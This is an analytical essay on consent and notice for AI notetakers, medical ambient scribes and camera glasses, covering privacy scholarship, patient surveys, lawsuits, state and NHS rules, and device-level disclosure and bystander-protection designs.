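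Notetakers do badly on the first two conditions. Someone with six meetings a day might face six requests, and few people can picture what a vendor might do with a transcript in three years. Corren, another legal scholar, argues that when consent decisions burden people heavily, companies are probably too powerful and the regulator has probably done too little.

Solove adds that asking for consent more rigorously can make matters worse. People who face constant requests agree just to stop the requests, and their documented agreement may embolden the company to do more with the data. He cites a study by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler in which requiring people to click "I agree" next to a contract's terms raised readership by only 1%.

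A spoken question in a meeting is better than a click in that the builder has at least heard it, but a person is harder to refuse than a pop-up window. The manager probably hasn't read the vendor's terms either, so couldn't tell the builder who would get the audio.

In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) propose strengthening consent through a standard of *demonstrably informed consent*, under which whoever asks for consent must produce reliable evidence that the other person understands the important terms. They point out that companies already test comprehension in online ethics training, and their preliminary experiments suggest that similar tests could work for consent. The manager might have to ask the builder, "Who will receive this recording?" and get the right answer before switching the notetaker on.

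Asking for consent each time would suit a single important conversation, but few people would tolerate it before every weekly catch-up. The alternative is to ask once and let the answer cover all later meetings. Solove describes how Netflix wanted a similar arrangement. American law required customers to consent each time a company disclosed what they had watched, until Congress allowed one agreement to cover two years of viewing. The law professor William McGeveran objected that people who give blanket consent don't think of the particular films they would rather keep to themselves. Similarly, a builder who agrees to a notetaker for a whole project is thinking about delivery dates, and may have forgotten the agreement by the day the conversation turns to a colleague's illness.

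### Why limits on use might matter more

Such difficulties have turned many specialists against notice and consent. Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, says that privacy scholars are abandoning it "in droves". Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, find a wider problem in American law, which has come to rely more on consent while doubts have grown about whether consent can serve its legal purposes.

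Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, explains why better drafting won't fix notices. A notice that describes every use, recipient and exception is too long for anyone to read, but a short one leaves out the details that would change people's minds, such as who the company's partners are and what they have promised. She calls this the *transparency paradox*. "AI notes are on" is easy to understand but gives the builder almost no information. A full account would resemble the privacy policies of the twenty most-used apps, which averaged 3,964 words in 2018, according to figures Solove quotes.

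Nissenbaum explains why consent can work in medicine even though patients only partly understand the operations they agree to. Their protection comes from doctors' training, licensing, professional codes and a system that broadly serves their interests, rather than from the consent form. People who consent to data collection online usually have only the agreement to protect them.

Her own approach starts from the rules, or *informational norms*, that already govern information in each part of life. They specify who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it may be shared. Patients expect their doctor to share their records with a specialist but not to sell them to a marketing company. The builder told the manager about the supplier so that they could plan the work. A transcript that the manager uses for planning fits that understanding fairly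 well. If the vendor trains a model on the remark, both the recipient and the purpose have changed, and ticking a consent box does not make that change appropriate.

Solove keeps consent but would greatly reduce what it permits. Because most privacy consent is doubtful, he would treat it as a weak licence, valid only if the company meets four duties. The company must ask in a way that suits the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own, and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. Solove gives AI training as an example of an unexpected use. If people would not reasonably expect it, a company could not rely on a sentence in its privacy notice or even on an "accept" button.

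His duty of loyalty is difficult to apply to notetakers. A website has one customer whose interests it can put first, but a notetaker's vendor works for the manager while holding the builder's words. If the two disagree about what the builder promised, the vendor will be disloyal to one of them whether it hands over the transcript or withholds it. It could still avoid exploiting the builder's words for its own benefit, which is probably as much loyalty as an observed person can expect from someone else's supplier.

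Tying the rules to expectations is also risky. If notetakers become so common that everyone assumes one is running, vendors will say that people reasonably expect recording, and eventually training. Solove answers that "reasonable" refers to a standard of conduct, not to whatever people have got used to. A regulator would then have to decide the standard, which involves the kind of judgement about other people's preferences that notice was supposed to avoid. Solove admits that a law that made all these choices for people would be too controlling, because some of them knowingly trade their data for something they want.

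Limits on use also depend on notice more than their supporters sometimes suggest. The builder cannot complain about a vendor they have never heard of. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, Susser (2019) agrees with critics that consent mostly fails, but thinks they had no good reason to reject notice too. Someone needs to understand a great deal to give informed consent, but much less to withhold a sensitive remark, ask an expert for help or exercise a legal right. He argues that notice can also be short once it no longer has to justify a waiver.

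### Four people who did not choose the recorder

If the manager starts the notetaker at a weekly meeting with an employee, the employee can do little about it even when told, because few people can walk out on their boss. Staying quiet isn't safe either if the software reports each person's share of the talking time. Asking "Does anyone mind?" in front of the team is hardly better, since an employee who minds must say so to the person who decides on their pay rise. Richards and Hartzog would call a yes in these conditions coerced. In guidance that Solove quotes, the EDPB similarly says that consent "cannot and should not" be the legal basis for most data processing at work.

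A rule about what happens to the transcript serves the employee better. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), a study of an AI tool that helps people think about a meeting's purpose beforehand, warns that using such information in negotiations and performance reviews could widen the power gap between employers and employees. A firm could promise to use transcripts only as a record of decisions and write down any exceptions in advance, such as harassment investigations. It should also restrict who can open them, because a manager can't forget what they have read when they appraise an employee.

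A *job applicant* is in some ways well placed to consent. Interviews are infrequent, and the applicant can easily imagine a clumsy answer being held against them later, so they have good reason to think carefully before agreeing. But they also want the job and may fear that refusing will make them look difficult or secretive, so even fully informed consent may be coerced. The employer can reduce the pressure by making handwritten notes the default and letting applicants opt for the notetaker through someone who takes no part in the hiring decision, though the interviewer will still see which applicants chose it.

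Some applicants would have good reason to choose to have their interview transcribed. An interviewer may forget half of what a nervous applicant said, or remember their accent better than their answers, so relying on the interviewer's memory is not obviously fairer than relying on a transcript. But applicants gain from the transcript only if they can see it. If only the employer has a copy, the applicant bears most of the risk while the employer gets most of the benefit.

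A *passer-by* filmed by someone wearing smart glasses has perhaps two seconds to respond. A sound or a light may let them turn away, but the camera usually has them in view by then. Asking everyone on a busy street for consent is impossible, so a rule requiring it would in effect ban filming there, even by tourists and people documenting a crime. Limits on how recordings are used suit this case best. People on a street expect strangers to see them and soon forget them, so a picture that the wearer looks at once departs from that expectation much less than a searchable archive of faces.

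A *deaf participant* who relies on live captions in a meeting is the user of a system that transcribes everyone else. If each hearing colleague must consent, any one of them can shut the deaf participant out of the conversation. Even a friendly request for consent may force that person to explain a disability they would rather not discuss. Notice is easier to defend here, because colleagues should know that software is processing their words, and they remain free to choose those words. They can also fairly insist that the captions be deleted once everyone has read them, since the deaf participant can follow the conversation live without the vendor keeping it or training on it.

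That person is also entitled to notice in a form they can use. They will miss a spoken announcement that another participant's notetaker is running unless the captions are already on.

### When everyone must agree

If a group records a meeting only when everyone agrees, and each person independently refuses with probability *r*, the chance that all *n* people agree is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a refusal rate of 5%, everyone agrees in about 66% of eight-person meetings and about 8% of fifty-person meetings. At that rate, at least one refusal is more likely than not in meetings of fourteen or more people.

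| People asked | All agree if each refuses 1% of the time | 5% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 8 | 92% | 66% | 43% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.5% |

The 5% figure is only an illustration, and real refusals aren't independent. If people object mainly to recording certain subjects, refusals will cluster in meetings about those subjects and leave other meetings unaffected. If the objections come from particular people, a team that includes one determined objector will never record anything, even if other teams record every meeting.

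The formula also works only if unwilling people speak up. If half of them keep quiet, the share of eight-person meetings with no spoken objection rises from 66% to about 82%, and somebody is unwilling in nearly a fifth of those meetings. A manager who reports that nobody ever minds may have staff who are too nervous to object.

Consent is easier to get in large meetings than the table suggests, because an audio notetaker captures only those who speak. If five people talk at a fifty-person briefing, and the software records no images or names, only those five are recorded. At a 5% refusal rate, all five would agree about 77% of the time. Better terms could also help. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes in automotive engineering, asked people whether they would accept a recording that the system deleted after processing and used for nothing else. The 41 answers averaged 1.59 on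 a scale from 1 for yes to 4 for no, with a median of 1. Twelve people raised the most common objection, that personal or confidential information needed protection. If strict terms cut refusals from 5% to 1%, the chance of fifty people all agreeing would rise from 8% to 61%.

In most small meetings, one person's refusal should be enough to stop the group from using the AI. Otherwise, a company the objector did not choose receives their words and may keep them for years, which is much harder to put right than the inconvenience of writing the minutes by hand.

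But a veto does not always protect the weaker party. An employee at a disciplinary hearing may want a recording because nobody will believe their account against the manager's. If anyone can block the recording, the manager can. Similarly, a colleague who vetoed the deaf participant's captions would be preventing that person from taking part. One person's refusal should therefore stop a recording made for convenience, but not one that somebody needs for access or protection. In those cases the objector is entitled to the narrowest recording that meets the need.

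Partial remedies can sometimes avoid the conflict. Pausing works well when people object to having a particular topic recorded, provided that anyone can start the pause and the software then stops sending audio. A small drawback is that asking for a pause reveals that something sensitive is coming, and the gap in the transcript shows later readers where it was.

Removing one speaker is harder. On a video call with separate audio streams, the platform could leave out the objector's stream before transcription. In a shared room, the microphone picks up everyone together, so the software has to process the objector's voice to work out which words to remove. Doing this reliably might require a voiceprint, which the objector would probably like even less than a transcript. Redaction also leaves in the other speakers' replies. If the transcript has the manager replying, "No, we can't wait until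 May just because you don't trust the supplier," any reader can guess what the missing speaker said. Redaction may therefore satisfy someone who only wants to keep their voice or name out of the vendor's files, but not someone who wants to keep the remark secret.

### What people are owed afterwards

Even if the manager had asked properly and the builder had said yes, the recap would still contain the false claim that the supplier will miss March. Agreeing to a record of the conversation doesn't mean accepting errors in it, so the manager and the vendor would still have obligations to the builder after the call.

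Susser recounts that in 1973 a committee at the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare drew up principles for computerised records. The committee wanted no secret systems of personal records, and it wanted people to be able to find out what a record contained, correct it, and prevent its use for a new purpose without their consent. It also expected organisations to make sure the data were reliable enough for their intended use. The Federal Trade Commission's version for websites, issued in 2000, kept notice, choice, access and security but largely dropped the requirements about reliability and purpose. Both of those requirements matter a great deal for a machine-written summary of what somebody said.

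The easiest duty to meet is to send a copy of the summary to everyone whose words it reports, soon after the meeting, while they still remember what they said. Nobody has to share handwritten notes, but the case for sharing an automatic summary is stronger because readers are likely to take it for a neutral record rather than one person's impression, and because a company the builder never chose may hold the full text it was made from. The case is weaker when the manager uses the summary only as a memory aid. Once the manager forwards it or makes a decision based on it, the builder has a strong claim to see it.

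Correcting a summary is simple when the software has plainly misheard, but people also disagree honestly about what they meant. The builder should not be able to rewrite a promise they now regret. It would be fairer to attach their correction to the summary, so that later readers see both versions. Checking who is right may require the audio, so the vendor could keep it for a few days and then delete it, as long as everyone knows the deadline.

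People have a stronger claim to *deletion* for some parts of the record than for others. Nobody else has much need for the builder's voiceprint or, after the checking period, the audio. But a transcript belongs in a sense to everyone who spoke, and if any of them could erase it, the manager could destroy an employee's evidence. The builder can reasonably ask to have personal remarks unrelated to the project removed, but not the sentence in which they agreed a price.

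The builder's strongest claim is that the vendor should not train on their words. Training does not improve the record of the meeting, the builder is unlikely to expect it, and the vendor may be unable to undo it. The manager cannot fairly give permission on the builder's behalf in exchange for a cheaper subscription. A vendor that wants the data should ask each speaker separately and provide the same service to those who refuse. Removing names first reduces the risk, but the vendor is still taking data from people who are not its customers.

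These duties assume that people know enough to make a request. The builder's partner, whose telephone call came through the wall, does not know that the recording exists, so will not ask for a copy or a correction. The manager and the vendor should delete that call as soon as they find it, without waiting for a request.

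## What should patients be told before an AI scribe listens?

Suppose the builder sees a doctor about back pain, brings their partner along, and halfway through mentions drinking to get to sleep. An ambient scribe records the whole conversation. Researchers have studied consent to passive AI more directly in consultations like this than in any other setting. Clinics ask permission in very different ways, and several new rules don't require them to ask.

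### A sign, a form or a question

Informing patients with a sign in the waiting room takes no time from the appointment, but patients must notice the sign, work out what "ambient documentation" means and raise any objection themselves.

A consent form at registration gives the clinic a written record and lets a patient refuse without facing the doctor. It also adds work for the receptionist and another document for the patient to read. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, argues in Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that clinics should ask for this consent separately from their other paperwork and let patients withdraw it. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she says.

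Most clinics that publish their practice have the clinician ask for consent aloud at the start of the visit, as Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) found in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*. Vendors largely leave the matter to hospitals. A spoken request takes up the clinician's time, and one doctor in the study called it a waste when "you are counting every second of a visit". It also makes refusing awkward for the patient. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" another doctor asked. One patient suggested that the front desk ask instead, so that nobody felt pressured into agreeing.

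Some hospitals combine these methods. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it gets written consent once a year, plus spoken consent at each visit from the patient and everyone else in the room. Lawrence and colleagues similarly recommend giving patients information before the visit, perhaps through the hospital's website, and getting a short confirmation just before it starts. The builder could then read the details at home, and the partner would also be asked for consent.

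The wording of a disclosure matters as much as how it is delivered. Abridge, a large scribe vendor, suggests that doctors tell patients a tool will record the conversation to help write the note, and then ask whether that is okay. Unlike a sign, this script asks for the patient's agreement, but it doesn't mention AI, Abridge or what happens to the audio. Because the app runs on the doctor's smartphone, a patient could reasonably agree thinking the recording would stay there.

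### What patients accept when they know more

Lawrence and colleagues studied an early trial of AI scribes at NYU Langone Health, a large academic health centre in New York. They invited 34 clinicians in 2024, and watched and interviewed the 18 who accepted. Separately, 103 patients who said a scribe had been used at one of their appointments were paid $30 to complete an hour-long online survey about their own visits and hypothetical ones.

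Of these patients, 77 were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 61 did not want the vendor to have their data. So at least a third must have held both views, although a scribe that runs on a vendor's servers has to send the vendor some data.

The researchers also compared a brief explanation with a fuller one. After the brief version, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to the scribe. Only 57 (55.3%) agreed when the explanation covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved, so about a third of those who had accepted the scribe changed their minds.

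These appear to be survey answers rather than decisions in a real appointment, where refusing is harder. The fuller version also added several facts at once, so nobody can tell which put people off. The patients were also unusual in that their average age was 37, about four-fifths had a degree, and all spoke English.

Still, the drop in agreement deserves to be taken seriously, because nearly all the patients rated three facts as important to their decision: how the clinic would use the audio, where the clinic would send it, and who could listen to it. A clinic that leaves these out may get more agreement because patients don't know what they are agreeing to.

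Many of the clinicians didn't know either. One was uncomfortable to learn from the product team that the recordings' contents could be stored for up to a year and studied to improve the technology. Asking doctors to explain more will achieve little unless the hospital first finds out the answers and gives them to doctors in plain language.

Refusals can be very rare in practice. Lawrence and colleagues cite Tierney and others' evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses of AI scribes at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused. The clinics used standard notices, such as signs or a spoken explanation. This is much better evidence of what patients do than a survey of 103 people, but it doesn't show what they understood. Some may have missed the sign, and others may have disliked the idea but not wanted to argue with their doctor.

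Clinicians can also keep refusals down by choosing whom to ask. Some at NYU Langone relied on a "gut feeling" to spot "the patients who won't like it", and didn't use the scribe with them. That may be considerate, but a clinic's refusal rate can then leave out the people most likely to refuse.

Patients who agree to a scribe may still withhold information. In the NYU Langone survey, 63.1% said that a scribe would not change their behaviour during a routine physical examination. But 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illicit activity. People often mispredict their own behaviour, but if even some of these predictions are right, the builder might keep quiet about the alcohol and be prescribed a drug that is dangerous to take with it.

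Most of the patients (77.7%) also wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks, a question few doctors could answer immediately.

### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo says he learned a scribe had recorded him only when he read his notes from a July 2025 appointment at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego. He sued in the county's Superior Court that November. He alleges that Abridge's software automatically wrote in patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when nobody had asked them (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). He also says the clinic apologised and told him the recording could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month.

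If this is true, it is worse than a doctor forgetting to ask, because a sentence that the software adds by default shows only that the software was running. It casts doubt even on the records of patients who did agree. The recording might not show whether a patient agreed, because a doctor who asks properly does so before switching it on. It is better for the clinician to enter the patient's answer, with "declined" as an option, and for the patient to be able to see the entry.

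Saucedo relies on California's all-party consent rule and on the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which his lawyers argue requires written authorisation before a clinic shares identifiable medical information with an outside company. He wants damages, corrected records and a court order against using the scribe without proper consent. He estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California's recording law allows $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million.

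Sharp has declined to comment on the allegations. The case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, and no ruling appears to have been reported since.

In April 2026 three other patients brought similar claims in federal court against two Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, also over Abridge's scribe. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* alleges that both sent confidential consultations to outside systems without informed consent.

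A November lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio focuses more on what the vendor allegedly did with the audio afterwards. According to Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, the suit alleges that Abridge used families' conversations to improve its products and that some parents gave consent without being told this. The parent who sued says nobody mentioned the scribe at all. The hospital strongly disputes the claims. Ohio generally requires only one participant's consent to a recording, so a parent there may gain more by challenging the vendor's use of the audio than by challenging the recording itself.

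### Which rules require a yes

California's AB 3030 applies to clinics that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about their clinical information. Since January 2025, these messages have had to include a disclaimer that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a human, as ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers' AI-Generated Patient Communications* explains. If an AI writes to the builder about their back, the clinic must include both unless a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. AB 3030 does not require anyone to warn the builder that a scribe will record the visit.

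In California, the duty to ask comes instead from the state's recording law. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) advises clinicians to explain the tool in plain language, get spoken consent from everyone present, note it in the chart, and stop recording if anyone withdraws it. The center considers written consent unnecessary when the scribe is used "solely to support clinical documentation" for treatment or the clinic's own operations. Saucedo's lawyers read California law more strictly. Even under the center's reading, a clinic whose vendor trains on the recordings would struggle to show that documentation was the only purpose.

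Two states passed laws on scribes in 2026, and both require notice to patients. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) quotes that state's 43-word law in full. Providers who use AI to document a visit must notify the patient and afterwards check the AI's work for accuracy. The Rhode Island General Assembly announced that patients would be able to opt out, and JUCM's *States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws* also reports an opt-out. The law's text contains no such right, so a patient who objects may have to depend on the clinic agreeing not to use the scribe.

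Louisiana came closer to requiring consent. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* explains that the original bill would have made clinicians get spoken consent, and work without AI transcription if the patient declined. Legislators removed both requirements. Since 1 August, clinicians have had to tell patients aloud before making any recording that AI will transcribe, but the law gives patients no express right to refuse. It doesn't cover people who come with the patient, so it wouldn't require a clinician to tell the builder's partner. A licensing board can discipline a clinician who breaks the rule, but patients can sue only over gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

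England also does not require explicit consent, but it lets patients refuse. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells clinicians to rely on implied consent when they use a scribe for a patient's own care. Because scribes are new, clinicians must announce them at the start of each session, and they cannot use the tool if the patient objects. In New Orleans, whether a patient can be seen without the scribe depends on the clinic's policy.

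NHS England's suggested wording covers the recording, the automatic notes, the clinician's review and the deletion of the audio, but it doesn't include the vendor's name or the patient's right to refuse. NHS England expects clinics to explain the right to object in writing or aloud, but a patient who hears only the suggested wording might assume they have no choice. NHS England also foresees clinics dropping the spoken notice for patients who already know the technology, which seems premature if nobody has told those patients that they can refuse.

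Lawmakers have been stricter about therapy. Illinois requires therapists to get written consent before using AI for support such as notes in a recorded or transcribed session, according to Mondaq's *Illinois becomes the first state to regulate the use of AI*. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) describes a similar requirement in a separate Rhode Island law. Maine requires mental health professionals to get consent before using ambient listening, according to Holland & Knight.

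| Rule | What it covers | What the patient gets |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | AI-generated messages about clinical information | Notice that AI wrote the message |
| California's recording law | Confidential conversations, including consultations | Consent from everyone recorded |
| NHS England's guidance | Scribes used for a patient's own care | Notice at the start and a right to refuse |
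| Rhode Island's scribe law | AI that documents visits | Notice |
| Louisiana, Act 649 | Recordings that AI will transcribe | Spoken notice before recording starts |
| Illinois and Rhode Island therapy laws | AI used in recorded therapy sessions | Written consent |
| Maine's mental health law | AI recording tools in mental health care | Consent |

The stricter rules for therapy fit what patients say about self-censorship, but they depend on the type of appointment, not on what patients discuss. The builder raised a drinking problem during a visit about back pain. In Rhode Island, a therapist would need the builder's written consent to record that conversation with a scribe, while a family doctor would only need to give notice.

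Rules also differ on whether patients can check what the scribe heard. NHS England says that patients' right to copies of their data covers any audio and transcripts the organisation still holds. In August 2026 a trial judge in Washington State ruled the opposite way under that state's medical records law. Gail Raphael had asked for the recording of a video appointment, at the end of which her doctor stopped treating her. The judge held that the clinic could withhold the recording because it served an "administrative purpose", helping the doctor write the note. Henry reports in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that medical associations had compared such audio to dictation or handwritten notes. The recordings do serve a similar purpose, but handwritten notes don't preserve the patient's exact words, which a patient who disputes the final note would have good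 reason to want.

### How much should the clinic say?

The best argument for keeping consent requirements light is that patients benefit from scribes too. In Ruppelt, Anthony and Farmer's *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* (2026), the family doctor Eric Boose says his scribe has brought back "old-fashioned medicine" because he can talk to patients without typing. Patients also suffer when their doctors are exhausted. *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a 2025 study of 263 clinicians in which the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after they began using scribes. That is a large fall, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of it the scribes caused.

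Long explanations use up some of the time that scribes save, and can alarm patients without helping them. One doctor in the NYU Langone study said that some patients ask why they need to be consulted at all, and that "the asking in itself causes suspicion". A patient who refuses because of a vague worry avoids a very small risk but may get a distracted doctor and a worse note.

This is a good reason to keep the explanation short, but not to leave out facts that would change a patient's answer. Patients who would refuse if they knew about the vendor have not really accepted the scribe. The extra attention they get from the doctor doesn't entitle the clinic to decide for them, particularly when the doctor can still take notes by hand.

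A useful explanation can be short. The doctor could say: "I'd like to use software that records us and drafts my notes. The audio goes to a company called Abridge, which deletes it within a month and can't use it for anything else. You can say no, or ask me to stop at any time. Is that all right?" Saying this takes about 20 seconds, or less than seven minutes in a day with 20 patients. Patients who want more detail could read it before the visit, and regular patients would need only a reminder and the same closing question.

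The doctor can tell patients that the vendor won't train AI on their recordings only if that is true. If the vendor does, the doctor has to say so and ask for separate consent to it. A hospital can avoid this by forbidding training in its contract. That also removes one of the likelier reasons for patients to refuse the scribe, so hospitals that want quick consent have an interest in negotiating strict terms.

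An opening question can't cover everything a patient will bring up. When the builder mentions the drinking, the doctor should offer to turn the scribe off and write that part by hand. The first remark will already be in the recording, so the doctor should also ask whether the builder wants it left out of the note. Sometimes the doctor will have to keep it in, because the next doctor to prescribe for the builder may need to know about the alcohol.

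## How should devices in shared spaces make themselves known?

A doctor can explain an ambient scribe in 20 seconds because the doctor knows the software is on and the patient is in the room. In most shared spaces, nobody is in that position. The customers in the Antwerp café don't know who around them is wearing camera glasses, and a visitor to an office may pass several microphones before meeting anyone who could explain them. Engineers have spent about 25 years looking for ways to build a warning into the devices.

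### Computers meant to disappear

Disclosure is difficult partly because many designers wanted people to stop noticing computers. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991) wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". He expected each room to hold hundreds of computers that people would use without thinking about them. But a notice has to draw people's attention away from whatever they are doing.

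Weiser warned that a single rogue device in a room "could potentially record everything that happened there", and that records of people's movements could be stifling if bosses, officials or marketing firms had them. He liked a rule proposed by Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University, that computers should have the same privacy safeguards as the physical world and no more. In the physical world, a burglar can break through a locked door but leaves evidence. A hidden notetaker breaks Morris's rule because it leaves no evidence for the people it records to find.

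Still, Weiser's ideal leaves room for notice. One of his examples of a technology that has disappeared is the street sign, which people read without being aware of reading. The sign is in plain view, and people read it this way only because they learned to read long ago. A recording signal could become just as familiar. A tiny camera in a spectacle frame, by contrast, is hard to notice because the person in front of it may never have seen it.

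Weiser also described his computers mostly from the user's side. In his story, a woman named Sal can't remember someone called Mary, so she searches for recent meetings with more than six people she had not met with before, and finds Mary's name and biography. Mary had chosen to share the biography, but Weiser doesn't say whether anyone had asked her about the searchable record of who met whom. Later writers wanted invisibility to be a choice. The P2P Foundation's *Ethical Guidelines for Ubiquitous Computing*, for example, argues that "seamlessness" must be optional and that systems must be able to reveal themselves.

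### A notice that a phone can read

Langheinrich (2001), in *Privacy by Design*, tried to turn privacy law into rules for designing such systems. Langheinrich, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, proposed six principles:

- *notice* that a system is collecting data
- *choice and consent*, with more on offer than "take it or leave it"
- *anonymity and pseudonymity* where a service doesn't need to know who someone is
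- *proximity and locality*, meaning that a personal device records only while its owner is present, and that data stay near the place where the device collected them
- *adequate security*, in proportion to how sensitive the data are
- *access and recourse*, so that people can see their data and hold the collector to its promises

He wanted these principles to prevent accidents and to help people who were willing to respect others' privacy, and did not expect them to stop spies. Suppose a woman leaves a coffee cup with a recording function in a colleague's office, and finds in the evening that the colleague has spent the day gossiping about her. Under the proximity principle, the cup would have stopped recording when she left. The same rule would work for a notetaker left running on a laptop when a manager walks out of a meeting. Unlike an announcement, it protects people who never notice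 the device.

Langheinrich proposed that buildings and devices give notice by broadcasting a description of what they collect in a standard machine-readable format. An office might send one declaration to everybody who came through the front door. A small device with little battery power could carry a radio tag linking to a web page, and a person's phone could make the announcement for any devices that person wore.

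He took the format from the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was then developing for websites. A site using P3P would describe in code what data it collected, why, for whom and for how long, and the visitor's browser would compare this with the visitor's settings. Langheinrich thought a building's declaration need only list the kinds of data collected, and could even overstate them by declaring audio recording in every room when only some had microphones. Such a declaration is easy to write but much less useful to a visitor who wants to know whether to lower their voice in a particular room.

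The following year, in *A Privacy Awareness System for Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Langheinrich, 2002), he described a prototype called pawS. If the builder visited an office where a camera tracked people's positions, it would work like this:

1. A beacon near the entrance broadcasts the office's data collections over a short-range wireless link.
2. The builder's phone passes the message to a *privacy proxy*, a program on the internet that holds the builder's preferences.
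3. The proxy contacts the office's own proxy and fetches the policy for each service.
4. It compares the policies with the preferences, finds that the builder objects to tracking, and declines. The office then turns the tracking service off.

The office's database would store the builder's data together with the policy that applied when it collected them. Staff who wanted to use the data would have to enter their identity and purpose, and the database would withhold anything that the policy didn't allow. The database worked in the prototype, but Langheinrich only simulated the beacon. Visitors also couldn't refuse compulsory collection, such as by a security camera, and their phones could only detect it and record its stated policy.

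P3P never gained the support that this plan needed. Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006) report in *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* that the new version lacked enough support from implementers to become an official standard, and the W3C retired the document in 2018. The format also provided no way to check whether a site followed its policy. Companies had little to gain from publishing precise statements that customers' software could use to reject their sites, and observed people have even less influence over a company than its customers do.

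Carnegie Mellon University later tried online registries instead. Sadeh's *Design of a Privacy Infrastructure for the Internet of Things* describes how owners list their devices there and state how the data is used. People with the university's phone app can look up nearby devices and change any privacy settings they offer. A registry can include an old camera that can't broadcast anything, and volunteers can add devices whose owners haven't listed them. *A Generic Information and Consent Framework for the IoT* (2018) mentions a prototype that let people on the Carnegie Mellon campus locate its cameras. According to the university's *The Internet of Things (IoT) Privacy Infrastructure*, the team also wants its assistants to learn what each person cares about, so they don't send an alert for every thermostat.

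Volunteers can list a camera fixed to a wall, but not smart glasses whose wearer will leave the café in ten minutes. All these systems also require the observed person to own a phone, install an app and look at the screen. *Privacy-Aware Internet of Things Notices in Shared Spaces* (2020), a survey of the field, raises the question of how to notify people without using a smartphone. One possibility is to use another device's screen, such as a smart fridge that displays the settings of the coffee machine beside it. But according to the survey, the two manufacturers might then exchange people's data without those people knowing.

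### Finding a camera and refusing it

Unlike a broadcast notice, a detection app doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation, because it uses signals that the device already sends. Nearby Glasses, an Android app that Yves Jeanrenaud released in early 2026, scans for the short Bluetooth messages that many gadgets transmit. These messages include a code for the manufacturer, and the app warns its user when it detects the code of a company that makes camera glasses, such as Meta or Snap.

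The code identifies the company but not what the device is doing. A virtual-reality headset from the same company may set off the alert, and glasses may look the same whether or not they are filming. The customer in the café also has to work out who is wearing them. Such warnings will become less informative as glasses spread. Gao and colleagues cite a forecast by the market researcher IDC that annual shipments of glasses without displays will roughly double between 2026 and 2030.

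Other designs let people refuse. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews several, including glasses that recognise an open palm as stop and a thumbs-up as yes. The camera films the scene, and software detects raised hands and matches each to a person. If someone signals stop, the glasses stop recording or leave that person out. The glasses therefore have to film people to detect a refusal, and people must already have noticed the camera to refuse.

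People can avoid having to spot each camera by wearing a marker that signals camera glasses not to record. The marker can be a printed code on clothing, an infrared light or an ultrasonic beacon, but it works only if the glasses' maker has included software that responds to it. People also have to put the marker on before leaving home in case they meet a camera, and a visible marker may attract the attention they were trying to avoid. Infrared lights strong enough to dazzle a camera work without the maker's cooperation, but they still require people to wear special equipment so that strangers can use camera glasses.

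People can also use their phones to refuse recording. In one design, a person's phone broadcasts their preferences to nearby camera glasses, which then have to match each face to a phone. In another, the wearer sends a request to everyone within range, and each person taps "allow" or "deny".

*Automatic blurring* requires no action from the people in view. The research system BystandAR uses eye tracking and the direction of sounds to distinguish the person the wearer is interacting with from everyone else, and protects everyone else's images. This would help the customers at the next table in the café, though probably not the waiter taking the order. Blurring protects bystanders most if the glasses do it before sending a picture anywhere, because the AI provider then never receives the bystanders' faces.

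Blurring has practical drawbacks. One glasses user told Wang and colleagues that the battery lasted for only four ten-minute videos, even without software processing every frame. The software can also misjudge whom the wearer means to film. Bystanders can't see that it is working, so they may feel just as uneasy as they would without it.

A *physical shutter* solves this last problem. Anyone who can see a cover over the lens knows that the camera can't film them, even if they don't trust the manufacturer. The cover doesn't stop the microphone from recording, though. Researchers have built a version called PrivacEye, which closes the shutter when the wearer's eye movements suggest that the situation is private. This presumably works best when the wearer also feels that the situation is private, but a stranger may object for reasons that don't occur to the wearer.

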